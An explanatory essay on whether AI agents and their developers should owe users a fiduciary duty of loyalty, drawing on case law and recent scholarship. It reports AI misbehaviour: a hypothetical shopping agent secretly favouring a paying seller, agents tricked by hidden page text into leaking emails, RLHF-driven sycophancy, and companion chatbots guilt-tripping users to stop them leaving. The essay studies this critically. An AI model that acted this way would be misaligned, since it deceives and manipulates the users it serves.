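# A duty of loyalty for AI systems: avoiding conflicts of interest and telling users what affects their service

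## What is a duty of loyalty, and why ask it of an AI system?

A duty of loyalty is a legal obligation to act for the benefit of another person, and not for oneself or a third party. Trustees owe it to their beneficiaries, lawyers to their clients, and company directors to their companies. Lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers now ask whether a similar duty should govern AI systems that advise people or act for them. Companies with their own commercial interests usually provide these systems, and users see little of how those interests affect the service.

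Suppose a user tells an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, to buy a certain item for less than $500. The agent finds the item at $450 from one seller and $425 from another, but buys it at $450 because the company that offers the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The user gets the right item within budget and never learns of the lower price. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, use this case to show a gap between law and computer science. A human buying agent who did the same would have breached the duty of loyalty. The software has no such duty today, and scholars dispute whether the software, its developer or the company that deploys it should owe one. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a paper on the design of conversational agents, describes the same gap for chat assistants, which can favour an advertiser over the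 user without the user knowing.

### Why the law adds loyalty to contract

Lawyers call a person who owes this duty a fiduciary, and the person served the principal or beneficiary. In the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), Lord Briggs adopted a definition of a fiduciary as a person who takes on a matter for someone else in circumstances that create trust and confidence. *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* (Galoob and Leib, 2018) emphasizes the fiduciary's power, meaning discretion or authority over another person's legal and practical interests, which leaves that person open to betrayal.

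Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, explains why a client who hires an expert often can't protect himself with an ordinary contract, in which he writes down what he wants and can sue if he does not get it. Nobody can foresee every situation, let alone write an instruction for each, and a client who gives an expert no discretion loses much of the benefit of hiring one. Watching the expert at work helps little, because the client usually hired him for a skill that the client lacks. Results are a poor guide too, because they have many causes. If a house does not sell, the owner can rarely tell whether the estate agent was lazy, the price too high or the market slow.

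Paying agents by results brings their interests closer to their clients' but doesn't fully align them. Sitkoff gives the example of an estate agent on a 5 percent commission who could raise the sale price by $1,000 with $100 worth of extra effort. The owner would want the agent to do the work, but the agent would earn only $50 for it and so has no reason to do it.

Fiduciary law leaves the expert free to act and lets the client hold the expert accountable afterwards. The standard is deliberately general so that a court can fill gaps in the contract with what the parties would have agreed to if they had foreseen the situation. The threat of that review is supposed to keep the expert honest.

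The user of a shopping agent is in much the same position. The user in the example set a price limit but did not say "take the cheaper of two identical offers" or "ignore your company's deals", and few people would think of saying so to a human buyer either. Checking is harder than with a human adviser. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, notes that users have no access to a developer's training data, evaluation procedures or plans for revision, and so cannot confirm for themselves that a system works in their interest. He adds that a doctor or teacher cannot alone set the terms of the relationship with a patient or student. An AI developer sets the terms by designing the system, and can later change both.

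### The rules on conflict and profit

Two prohibitions make up the core of the duty. Under the no-conflict rule, a fiduciary must not put himself in a position where his own interest may conflict with his duty, so he can break the rule without ever acting on that interest. Under the no-profit rule, he must not keep a profit that he makes out of his position. The principal can release him from either rule, but only by informed consent, which means agreeing while knowing the facts that matter.

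The classic case is *Keech v Sandford*, which the English Lord Chancellor, Lord King, decided in 1726. A trustee held a lease of the profits of a market for a child. He asked the landlord to renew it for the child, and when the landlord refused, he took a new lease for himself. Lord King found no fraud, and the child could not have had the lease, but he still made the trustee account to the child for it. He admitted that it might seem hard to make the trustee "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he thought that if trustees could take for themselves what landlords refused to their beneficiaries, few leases would ever be renewed for a beneficiary. A trustee who stands to gain from a refusal has little reason to argue against it, and a court could hardly find out afterwards how hard he had tried.

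The rule is thus a precaution. In *Bray v Ford* (1896), Lord Herschell said he thought it rested on the danger that a person in such a position will follow his interest instead of his duty, rather than on morality. Other judges have used grander language, as when Judge Cardozo, in the American case *Meinhard v Salmon* (1928), asked of fiduciaries "not honesty alone, but the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive". Galoob and Leib describe a long dispute among scholars over which view is right. Lord Herschell's view is easier to apply to AI because it does not depend on whether software can feel loyalty. It focuses on whoever has the temptation, which in the shopping example is the company that made the deal with the seller.

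Courts still apply the profit rule strictly. In *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd*, three businessmen left the firms to which they owed loyalty and took over a lucrative contract to recover the assets of a dead Georgian magnate. The trial judge put their net profit at $179 million, let them keep a quarter for their work and skill, and ordered them to hand over about $134 million. They asked the UK Supreme Court to change the law so that a fiduciary could keep whatever he would have earned without any breach. The court upheld the strict rule, according to a note on the case by the law firm Buddle Findlay. A fiduciary also cannot defend himself by arguing that the principal would have consented if asked. If the same rule bound a company that offers AI agents, the company could not defend a hidden commission with a survey showing that most users would not have minded.

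Giving up the profit is a different remedy from paying damages. Frankel, in *fiduciary duties*, an entry in a dictionary of law and economics, notes that fiduciaries must account for ill-gotten profits even where the client suffered no injury. Sitkoff explains this rule by the incentives it creates. Suppose the more expensive seller pays the AI company $40 for the sale, and the user loses $25. If the company owed only damages, it would keep $15 even after being caught, and the deal would still be worth making. If it has to hand over the full $40, it gains nothing and does better to tell the user in advance and ask for agreement. This works only if the payment is discovered, and a user who never hears of the $425 offer won't know to sue. Sitkoff acknowledges that a cunning fiduciary may count on the profit staying secret, and he points to punitive damages as the law's partial answer.

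The UK Supreme Court decided a close human parallel in *FHR European Ventures LLP and others v Cedar Capital Partners LLC* (2014). Cedar, a hotel consultancy, negotiated the purchase of the company behind the Monte Carlo Grand Hotel for a group of investors, who paid €211.5 million. The seller had also agreed to pay Cedar €10 million if the sale went through. The trial judge found that Cedar had not obtained the buyers' fully informed consent to this fee, and ordered it to pay them the €10 million. The Supreme Court went further and held that the money had belonged to the buyers from the start. They could therefore trace it into other assets, and would come ahead of Cedar's unsecured creditors if Cedar became insolvent. Part of the court's reasoning was that a secret commission, like the shopping agent's $25 on a smaller scale, very often comes out of the client's side of the bargain.

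Sitkoff writes that a fiduciary seeking the principal's consent must disclose every fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, and that even with consent the fiduciary must act in good faith and deal fairly. The parties to a trust cannot contract out of that minimum.

Not everyone who offers to help owes a duty of loyalty. In the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), car buyers complained that dealers had arranged their loans and taken commissions from the lenders, with little or no disclosure. The court held that the dealers owed no duty of loyalty, because they were plainly trying to sell cars at a profit, and an offer to find the best deal is not an offer to act selflessly. One customer, whose dealer's commission was 25 percent of the sum lent, did recover it, but under a consumer credit statute, because the lender's relationship with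 him was unfair. A chatbot on a retailer's own website looks much like the car dealers, while an agent that a company presents to users as their personal buyer looks more like Cedar. Riedl and Desai draw a similar line. They object to hidden seller preferences in an agent that a platform offers to help the user shop, and distinguish it from an assistant that openly represents a seller.

### Loyalty, care and helpfulness

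Fiduciaries also owe a duty of care, which concerns competence. Sitkoff describes it as the standard of a reasonable or prudent person in like circumstances, with any special skills the fiduciary has. In the shopping example, the agent found the $425 offer and passed it over because of the deal, which is a failure of loyalty. Missing the offer through a poor search would have been a failure of care. The user pays $450 either way, so the outcome of one purchase cannot show which duty the agent failed.

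According to Riedl and Desai, the companies that build large language models, the technology underneath today's assistants, have largely settled on training them to be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful model makes a clear attempt at the task, concisely and efficiently. An honest model gives accurate information and a fair account of its own abilities and uncertainty. A harmless model avoids offensive or discriminatory output and doesn't help with dangerous acts. The agent in the example did the task, stated nothing false and caused no harm that the user could see. It was still disloyal, because part of the benefit of its work went to someone other than the user.

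A critic could reply that a properly helpful agent would have understood that people prefer to pay less. Riedl and Desai suggest something similar, that an agent sent out for groceries has an implied instruction to buy at the best cost. Their account of honesty also rules out misleading the user, which might include staying silent about a cheaper offer. (A separate duty, the duty of candour, covers how much a system must volunteer.) So the $450 purchase also fails the existing tests if helpfulness and honesty are defined this strictly.

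Loyalty still adds something, as a change to the figures shows. If both sellers ask $425 and the agent chooses the one that pays its company a commission, the user gets the best price available and loses nothing, so it would be odd to call the agent unhelpful. Under the profit rule, however, the company would have to give the user the commission or get informed consent to keep it. Lange notes more generally that a developer can breach duties of this kind without harming any user.

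Advice can likewise be both good and disloyal. Galoob and Leib discuss an English case, *Item Software v Fassihi*, in which a director urged his colleague to bargain hard with their main supplier. This was plausibly sound advice for the company, but the director was secretly courting the same supplier for a business of his own. The talks collapsed, and the company alleged that he had wanted them to. Galoob and Leib conclude that loyalty depends partly on how a fiduciary deliberates, as well as on what he does. If the same applied to AI, how a system reaches a recommendation would matter even when the recommendation is defensible.

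Disloyalty need not involve a financial motive. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, an agent buying a record player passes over the cheapest seller because a more expensive one has committed to ending animal cruelty, a cause the agent learned to value in training. They count this as disloyal too, since the user paid more because of the developer's values. The case is weaker than the first, because nobody has taken a secret profit and some users would approve of the choice, but the agent still served an aim the user had not given it.

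### Loyalty as a design goal

The phrase "AI loyalty" comes from Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*. When they wrote, assistants such as Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and Cortana mostly played music, set reminders and answered simple queries. Aguirre and colleagues observed that companies present such products as working for the user's convenience, but may earn their money from data, advertising and sales. The stakes were low at the time, but the group expected that to change once assistants began to choose daycare centres or manage investments.

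The paper defines an AI system as loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes them transparent, and puts users' interests first. A product can therefore be more or less loyal, whereas the legal duty either binds a person or does not. The paper groups its criteria for loyalty under four headings.

The longest, "value alignment", starts with removing clear conflicts, such as recommendations that benefit the system's creators or funders financially. Where a conflict remains, the system should point it out prominently. Users or auditors should be able to see what the system is optimising, and preferably users should be able to adjust it, for instance by giving more weight to price than to speed. Ideally the system would learn users' values from their choices. "Decision transparency" means giving explanations that a user can follow, partly so that a person can intervene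 when an automated decision goes wrong. "Data integrity" means keeping track of where data came from and who has rights in it. The last heading, privacy, covers what the system retains and shares, and includes warning users when an action carries a privacy risk.

In the shopping example, the first heading would have required the company to refuse the seller's deal or the agent to disclose it clearly. A court would require more of a human buying agent, because the law calls for informed consent rather than disclosure alone and includes a duty to give up the profit, which the criteria lack. The criteria are stricter in other respects, such as letting users adjust the system's priorities, which a trustee does not have to let beneficiaries do. Agency law already treats protecting a client's confidences as part of loyalty, as the privacy heading does.

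Aguirre and colleagues thought that an AI system could be more loyal than a human professional, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. But the company behind it has revenue to protect, so they proposed that its income should depend on people using the assistant and not on what the assistant does, as with a subscription or the price of a phone. They also conceded that terms such as "best interest" would be hard to define in law. They therefore separated clear disloyalty, as when a system makes a worse choice for the user and its creator collects a kickback, from harder cases in which the user's interests are underspecified. The $450 purchase is an example of clear disloyalty.

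They presented loyalty as one version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act on chosen values. Alignment is broader, since a system could also be perfectly aligned with a corporation or a government. Lange sharpens the distinction by arguing that a system's behaviour may suit the user at a given moment even when the developer's choices about that system fall short of what the developer owes.

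Later work disagrees about how far the demand should reach. In *AI Loyalty by Design*, Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues (2021) asked "for whom does an AI system work?" and reserved the strongest requirements for systems where high loyalty is appropriate. Lange bases his account on long use. A general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and entrusted with personal context meets his conditions, but a shopping agent used once may not. For Riedl and Desai, who start from the law of agency, a single purchase is enough.

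## Who would owe the duty: the software, its developer or its deployer?

In the shopping example, the software picked the more expensive seller. The deployer, the company that offers the agent to users, made the deal that led to the choice. A separate developer may have trained the underlying model and known nothing about the deal. Scholars disagree about which of them should owe the user loyalty.

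The word "agent" causes some of the confusion. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) opens with two definitions. In computer science, a rational agent is a system that picks the actions it expects to score best on some measure of performance. In law, agency is a relationship in which one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The legal definition comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American agency law.

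### Why software cannot owe the duty itself

The legal scholar Adrian McCullagh argues that "AI agent" is a technological label and not an accurate legal description. According to his abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), AI systems have no legal personality, so they cannot give legal assent, take on fiduciary obligations, hold property or bear responsibility. Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's sole Reporter, or lead drafter, agrees that software is not a legal agent. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews her argument that an AI agent is "an instrumentality" and not the legal agent of its developer or of the person who puts it to use, however independently it works.

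A court could not order the shopping agent to hand over the seller's commission, because software cannot own anything. The threat of such an order would not influence the software either. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, points out that human agents stay loyal partly because they could lose their reputation, income or freedom if they breached their duty, and software has none of these to lose. A legislature could grant AI systems legal personality, but *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, argues that they would remain unfit to act as agents because trainers, providers and users would still give them competing instructions.

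Treating software as a legal agent would also have awkward side effects. Agency law treats a principal as knowing the material facts that its agent knows. So if the software processed the seller's page, and the page stated that the item could not be returned, the user would count as having known that. Mik doubts that a doctrine made for human memory can work for information stored in a neural network, where it is hard to extract.

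### Loyalty as a specification for software

Even if software cannot owe a duty, engineers can use the duty to describe how software should behave. Desai and Riedl treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", but don't want courts to apply it to software directly. They argue that ordinary engineering already meets some of the goals. AI agents act on the outside world largely through APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests, and an API can reject a request. For example, a payment API could enforce a user's $500 limit by rejecting any larger charge before money moves.

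The same interface would allow the $450 purchase. Desai and Riedl find that computer science has no counterpart to the duties of loyalty and conflict avoidance, and they want developers to add both to the values they train into models. A shopping agent trained this way would take the $425 offer despite the deal.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) also uses agency law to analyse AI agents. He lists four problems that arise when anyone acts for someone else: loyalty, unequal information, the limits of authority, and delegation to further agents. He doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale, so he calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activity visible and settle who is liable.

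The published version of the article, Kolt (2026), connects these problems to alignment. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observes that designers often leave something people care about out of a system's objective, and that the system may then push the omitted thing to an extreme. The shopping user left out "as cheaply as possible", but that omission doesn't fully explain the $450 purchase. The software chose the more expensive seller because the company had added an aim of its own. Without that aim, the software would have had no reason to prefer that seller, even if the user never mentioned price.

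Kolt also quotes Dylan Hadfield-Menell, another computer scientist, who describes a principal-agent problem in which the principal is the system's designer. If the designer is also the company with the deal, an agent that served this principal perfectly would buy at $450 every time. A specification of loyalty therefore has to name the user as the person served, but the company that writes it profits from leaving this out. The user cannot sue a specification, though courts and testers could use it as a standard for judging the company's product.

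### The company behind the product

Most of those who reject the software as a fiduciary assign that role to the company that provides it. *Agents Aren't Agents* imagines a literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to pitch a new author's book to hundreds of publishers. LitAI is the author's legal agent. A second literary agent might be LitAI's subagent, but the software can't be, because a subagent must be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests above LitAI's. The paper concludes that the service provider is the only plausible legal agent and would have to take full responsibility for what the software does.

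This fits the shopping example well. The company made the deal, received the commission and has the money to pay it back. Its position is much like that of Cedar, the hotel consultancy that had to give up its secret €10 million fee, except that the company uses software to do the buying.

The fit is worse when an outsider causes the disloyal purchase. Suppose the more expensive seller hides text on its page that tricks the software into choosing its offer. The user loses the same $25, but the company has made no deal and earned nothing, so it may have failed in its fiduciary duty of care but has not been disloyal. Outsiders have manipulated AI agents in tests cited by Cheong and colleagues, in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner made a request sound urgent. McCullagh writes that developers and deployers are ordinarily liable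 for a manipulated system only where their own conduct contributed to the risk, for example through inadequate security. He thinks this leaves some victims without a remedy, and suggests that legislatures consider strict liability (liability without fault) or compulsory insurance.

Often several companies are involved. One may train the model, another host it, and a third build the shopping app and write its system prompt, the instructions that users normally do not see. If the app's operator tells the model to prefer a seller, the operator has the conflict of interest. If the developer trained the model to prefer the developer's own shop, the operator may not know. Lange would assign the duty according to control, so whoever sets the training objectives would owe loyalty in setting them, and companies that share control would share the duties. Stanford HAI, a university institute, proposes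 classifying both developers and deployers as fiduciaries. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate discussion draft covered by Forkast, would also impose fiduciary-style duties.

If a rule binds both companies, the user doesn't have to find out whose instruction led to the $450 purchase. But it could also make a developer liable for a deal it had no part in. Cheong and colleagues warn that liability for every participant would penalise some who have little practical control. They suggest tools such as shifting the burden of proof to a defendant that controls the relevant evidence. In the shopping example, the company with the logs and the system prompt would have to show why the software passed over the cheaper offer.

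### How a product takes on the duty

A company doesn't become a fiduciary merely by selling software. *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, 2026) proposes that courts decide case by case, based on how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. The cases range from products that companies deliberately market in roles fiduciaries traditionally fill to systems that users credit with an authority the systems never claimed.

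Marks places the duty, where it arises, on the deployer. It covers only what the system in effect undertook to do, so a company that offers a medical chatbot does not take on everything a doctor owes a patient. Within that scope, loyalty would bar self-dealing and kickbacks, and the company could not use standard terms of service to avoid the duty. Marks thinks common-law courts could apply this test now, without legislation. He distinguishes the test from an older proposal to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", which he thinks failed because platforms lack a defined purpose and users do not really delegate tasks to them.

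If the company advertises the shopping agent as a personal buyer, the secret commission clearly breaches the duty under this test. The case is harder if the company advertises only a product search tool, but the software tells a user in conversation that it will look after their interests. Marks argues that what the system says can help create the duty, even though responsibility falls on the deployer. A company could then owe loyalty because of a sentence that none of its staff wrote, which gives it a strong reason to control how its product describes itself.

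Courts may not go that far. The car dealers in *Hopcraft* owed no duty of loyalty because they were plainly pursuing their own sales, and a company that earns its money from sellers' commissions could make the same argument. The argument would be most convincing if users could see where the money came from, which they can't do when the commission is hidden.

### Lange's four duties

Lange gives the fullest account of what a company would owe. He starts with the three-way relationship between user, AI system and developer, using "developer" for whichever company holds the relevant control. He argues that much earlier ethical work focused on the user and the system and paid less attention to the developer.

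For Lange, a fiduciary relationship depends on an undertaking, express or implied, to act in the user's interest, on which the user reasonably relies. Power over another person's interests isn't enough, since employers have such power over employees. Developers give this undertaking when they design an assistant to express attention and concern, which invites reliance. Lange judges the undertaking's strength by the product's purpose, how much users disclose and personalise, and how long the developer intends them to keep using it. Once the undertaking passes a threshold, all four duties apply. They are the same for a companion app as for a productivity tool, but satisfying them takes more with a companion app.

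Lange matches each duty to a risk of long use and to measures that the developer should take:

| Duty | Risk to the user | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Responses aim at keeping the user engaged instead of serving the user's interests | Separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the system's behaviour; have outsiders review training; record the reasons for decisions |
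| Care | Harm builds up too gradually for the user to notice | Monitor patterns across many users; set rules for intervening; let independent reviewers check claims that monitoring costs too much |
| Candour | The system suggests a commitment that the developer will not sustain, or changes without notice | Tone down such suggestions; announce material changes in advance, with reasons; give users time to leave and access to their history |
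| Good faith | The developer revises the system on grounds that users did not authorise | Review and document the grounds; where possible, leave the choice to users |

A shopping agent shows how the duties differ. If the company makes a deal with an expensive seller, the duty of loyalty is at issue, and candour would require the company to tell users before the deal takes effect. If a clumsy search instead makes the agent overpay by a dollar or two on most orders, the company could find the pattern in its records across all users, even though no single receipt would show it. Lange holds that a developer that could detect a harmful pattern and fails to look for it breaches the duty of care, however good its other decisions are.

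In Lange's example of bad faith, which involves no profit, a developer revises an assistant to push back more often because it believes this is better for users. The developer expects usage to fall, and it announces the change with reasons. Lange finds no breach of loyalty, care or candour, but he thinks the developer exceeded its authority, because users had not signed up for its view of what was good for them. A revision to meet a legal requirement or prevent abuse would be permissible if that was the real reason.

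Riedl and Desai call the agent that paid extra for a record player for the sake of animal welfare disloyal. Lange's scheme leads to a different verdict. The developer would breach good faith if it added the preference later because it thought users ought to share it, but not if it built the preference in from the start and disclosed it, since users sign up for the system as designed.

Lange claims that these duties apply even without proof of harm. He compares a developer to a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she profits. A good return does not excuse her, because her own stake compromised the decision. A developer therefore can't clear itself by showing that its system gives good answers. If the shopping company kept the deal but retrained its agent to choose the cheaper seller, purchases would improve, though the company would face the same temptation at the next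 update.

Lange's remedy is to eliminate a conflict if possible, neutralise it if not, and stop the conflicted activity if neither can be done. The company can eliminate the conflict its deal creates by ending the deal. An interest in keeping users engaged is harder to deal with. Lange sees no conflict in training on signals that track users' benefit, and he treats reliance on satisfaction ratings as, at first, a question of competence. He does see a real conflict in training on retention or revenue, and doubts that current methods can neutralise it, because the engagement measure is so closely tied to what the system learns to optimise.

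He writes that a conflict of interest is itself a breach, but also that loyalty allows commercial interests so long as they don't subordinate the user's. The two statements give different results if both sellers charge $425 and one pays a commission, because the company has a conflict but the user gives up nothing. The comparison with the trustee supports the stricter reading, as does the rule that a developer must eliminate a conflict if it can, since the company could refuse the commission.

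Lange limits his argument to companies that host the systems they offer and leaves open who owes what when people run a model on their own computers. His measures concern how a company organises itself and do not give individual users a legal claim. A user who overpaid by $25 would still need an argument like Marks's to get the money back.

### What follows from calling the user the principal

Pei (2026) reviews 62 academic, policy and practitioner sources in *AI Agents Are Not Agents* and finds that expectations of loyalty increasingly attach to the AI agent itself, as if it were separate from its provider, often with the user cast as its principal. Pei warns that this can obscure the provider's continuing control, and that it risks giving users responsibilities they cannot control and AI agents duties that are "ill-defined or even hollow".

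The danger is that agency law, which entitles a principal to loyalty, also makes the principal bear the consequences of what the agent does within its authority, including its mistakes. If a human agent orders the wrong size from a shop that takes no returns, the principal normally has to pay. That is tolerable when the principal chose the agent and can supervise and dismiss them. The user of an AI shopping agent can stop using it, but cannot inspect or change the model, system prompt or safety filters that shape each purchase.

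*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows where this way of thinking can lead. It gives the AI agent "the ultimate responsibility to shield the end user from harm", and gives the end user "the final responsibility" for using the whole chain of services. Once the user has agreed, the only responsibility the provider cannot avoid is for serious bugs, and a commission deal is not a bug. In the shopping example, the software would be responsible but unable to pay compensation, the user would bear the loss, and the company would keep the commission.

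Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, agrees that parties hidden behind an AI agent undermine the aims of agency law and that the law lacks adequate tools to deal with them, but she would adapt its existing tools rather than abandon them.

Pei's objection is strongest against the idea that the software itself owes loyalty to a user as its principal. It is weaker against Marks and Lange, who place the duty on a company. Under trust law, a person can receive loyalty without a principal's burdens, since the beneficiary of a trust does not ordinarily control the trustee or answer for the trustee's contracts. A user could be in a similar position. Pei's call for research also applies to a duty placed on a company, because nobody has yet settled when a user's reliance deserves protection or how much control a company must keep before it owes the duty.

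### The shop's own chatbot

Many AI agents openly belong to a business selling something. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a traveller who asks Alaska Airlines' AI agent to book a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300. The agent may do exactly what the traveller wants, but under agency law the traveller is at most the third party, the person the airline deals with through its representative. If another airline has a cheaper seat, no duty of loyalty requires Alaska's agent to mention it.

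The business still has to answer for what its chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot promised a price that the airline did not want to offer. DeMott suggests that liability could rest on the doctrine of apparent authority, which protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of what a principal has said or done, that an agent has authority to act. Mik doubts that customers see a business and its chatbot as separate parties, and notes that the tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the website. In her view, the business is liable simply because it used the tool. Under either theory, customers can hold the business to its chatbot's statements, but they cannot demand that the chatbot put their interests first.

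Anyone who tests an AI agent for loyalty must therefore first establish whom it serves. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a set of tests run in April 2026, has 40 scenarios for an agent that serves a consumer and 7 separate ones for an agent that serves a business. An agent that tells a shopper about a cheaper competitor might pass if it serves the shopper but fail if it serves the business.

Users also need to know whom an AI agent works for. In the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard argues that policymakers must ensure either that AI agents work for users or that users understand when the agents work for a corporation. On a shop's own website, the shop's logo may make this clear enough. It is less clear when a marketplace's assistant chooses among competing sellers, or when a shop's bot promises to search the whole web on the customer's behalf. Under Marks's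 test, such a promise could make the shop a fiduciary.

The difference also affects what a user can safely say. If a user tells a buyer acting for them to spend less than $500, the figure is an instruction that a legal agent would have to keep confidential. If they type the same sentence into the shop's chatbot, they have told the seller the most they will pay.

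## What counts as the user's welfare, and when should loyalty give way?

The user in the shopping example clearly wanted the lower price, but many requests are harder to interpret. Suppose a user wants to open a café with $40,000 of savings. She gives an AI assistant her business plan, which forecasts a yearly profit of $30,000, and asks what is good about it. The plan puts the rent at $6,000 a year, but the landlord's offer, which she has also pasted in, says $6,000 a month. With the correct rent, the café would lose $36,000 a year.

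An assistant that follows her literal instruction lists only the plan's strengths. One that serves her immediate preference, to feel encouraged, also says the café will be a success. One that serves the preference she would have if informed points out the rent, since almost anyone about to sign a lease would want to know about it.

Her best interests may differ even from her informed preference. Suppose she corrects the figure, finds a cheaper site, and learns that she still has only about a one-in-three chance of breaking even, but wants to try anyway. An assistant that serves her informed preference would help her do it well, while one that serves her best interests, as a cautious financial adviser might define them, would try to talk her out of it.

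Literal obedience is the weakest definition of loyalty, since even the $450 purchase satisfied it. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) contrast an obedience model, in which the fiduciary follows directions, with a best-interests model, which allows the fiduciary more discretion. They prefer the best-interests model for AI because instructions to a complex system are never complete and a product's design can manipulate which instructions people give. Their example is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident.

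That example is easy because the user loses almost nothing. The café is harder, and there the law limits the best-interests model. Gold writes in *Pernicious Loyalty* that an agent who paternalistically pursues a principal's best interests while disregarding the principal's known preferences exceeds a limit that is part of loyalty itself. So a loyal assistant should mention the rent without being asked, but it has no authority to obstruct the café once the user knows the odds and has decided. Here, following the user's informed preference comes closest to what the law would require.

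### Why approval is not loyalty

Developers cannot observe what users would want if they were fully informed, so many train their models on what people approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater who has not noticed the rent may well prefer the answer that praises the plan. The resulting tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment is called sycophancy.

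Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this training makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developer pushes for reward. Sycophancy grows if, among the answers the model would have given before this training, e^(βr) is higher on average for those that agree with the user than for those that correct the user.

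Suppose the untrained model praises the café plan half the time, and the reward model scores praise at 1 and correction at 0. Training raises the share of praise from 50 to 73 percent with β at 1, and to 88 percent with β at 2. If the model was already confident about the rent and praised the plan only 2 percent of the time, the share would rise to just 5 percent with β at 1. The same training would reduce flattery if the raters reliably rewarded correction, but Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that rewards often favoured agreement.

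Controlled studies suggest that users reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and others that developers have since replaced. The models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human respondents did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one exchange from the study in which a user had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and faulted the park.

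The group then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a model set up either to endorse what they had done or to question it. Those who got the flattering model were 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. The study had no neutral condition, so the effects of flattery and criticism can't be separated. It also measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. A developer that compared the two models by their ratings would still have kept the flattering one.

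Evidence from ordinary use supports this, with some complications. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the AI developer Anthropic, examined conversations with the company's assistant Claude for signs that they could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

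Approval was lower when users had seen the consequences. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", and they rated these conversations well below average. The low ratings are partly a result of how the cases were selected, because the researchers often identified them by the user's regret. Users who had come to believe something false, and apparently never found out, gave above-average ratings. A thumbs-up therefore reflects what the user prefers at the time, and may reveal little about what they would prefer if they were better informed.

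Training on feedback does not have to produce this result. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial prompts that invited bad answers of this kind, and found that selecting answers by the reward model's scores had little effect on the rate of bad answers. The reward model was less biased than one would expect from raw user ratings, but it did not correct the problem.

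Lange considers relying on satisfaction ratings a lapse of competence, but one that becomes disloyalty when the developer knows how the ratings fail and leaves them uncorrected because fixing them would reduce engagement. Since the 2026 studies, developers can hardly claim not to know how the ratings fail.

### Keeping the user in the conversation

Besides agreeing with users, some chatbots pressure them not to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied apps that offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations, 200 on each of six apps, and end each one with a goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of the replies to these goodbyes were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. Manipulative replies included guilt-tripping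 the user for leaving, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing the chatbot physically holding the user back.

The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and unlike the other five, it sold no premium extras at the time. This fits the idea that commercial incentives matter, but one app is weak evidence, and the audit could not show whether the other companies designed these replies or merely failed to prevent them.

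The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In May 2025, 1,161 participants chatted with a companion bot for 15 minutes and sent a goodbye. When the bot just wished them well, they stayed an average of 16 more seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained much of that increase. Other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain any tactic's effect. In 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

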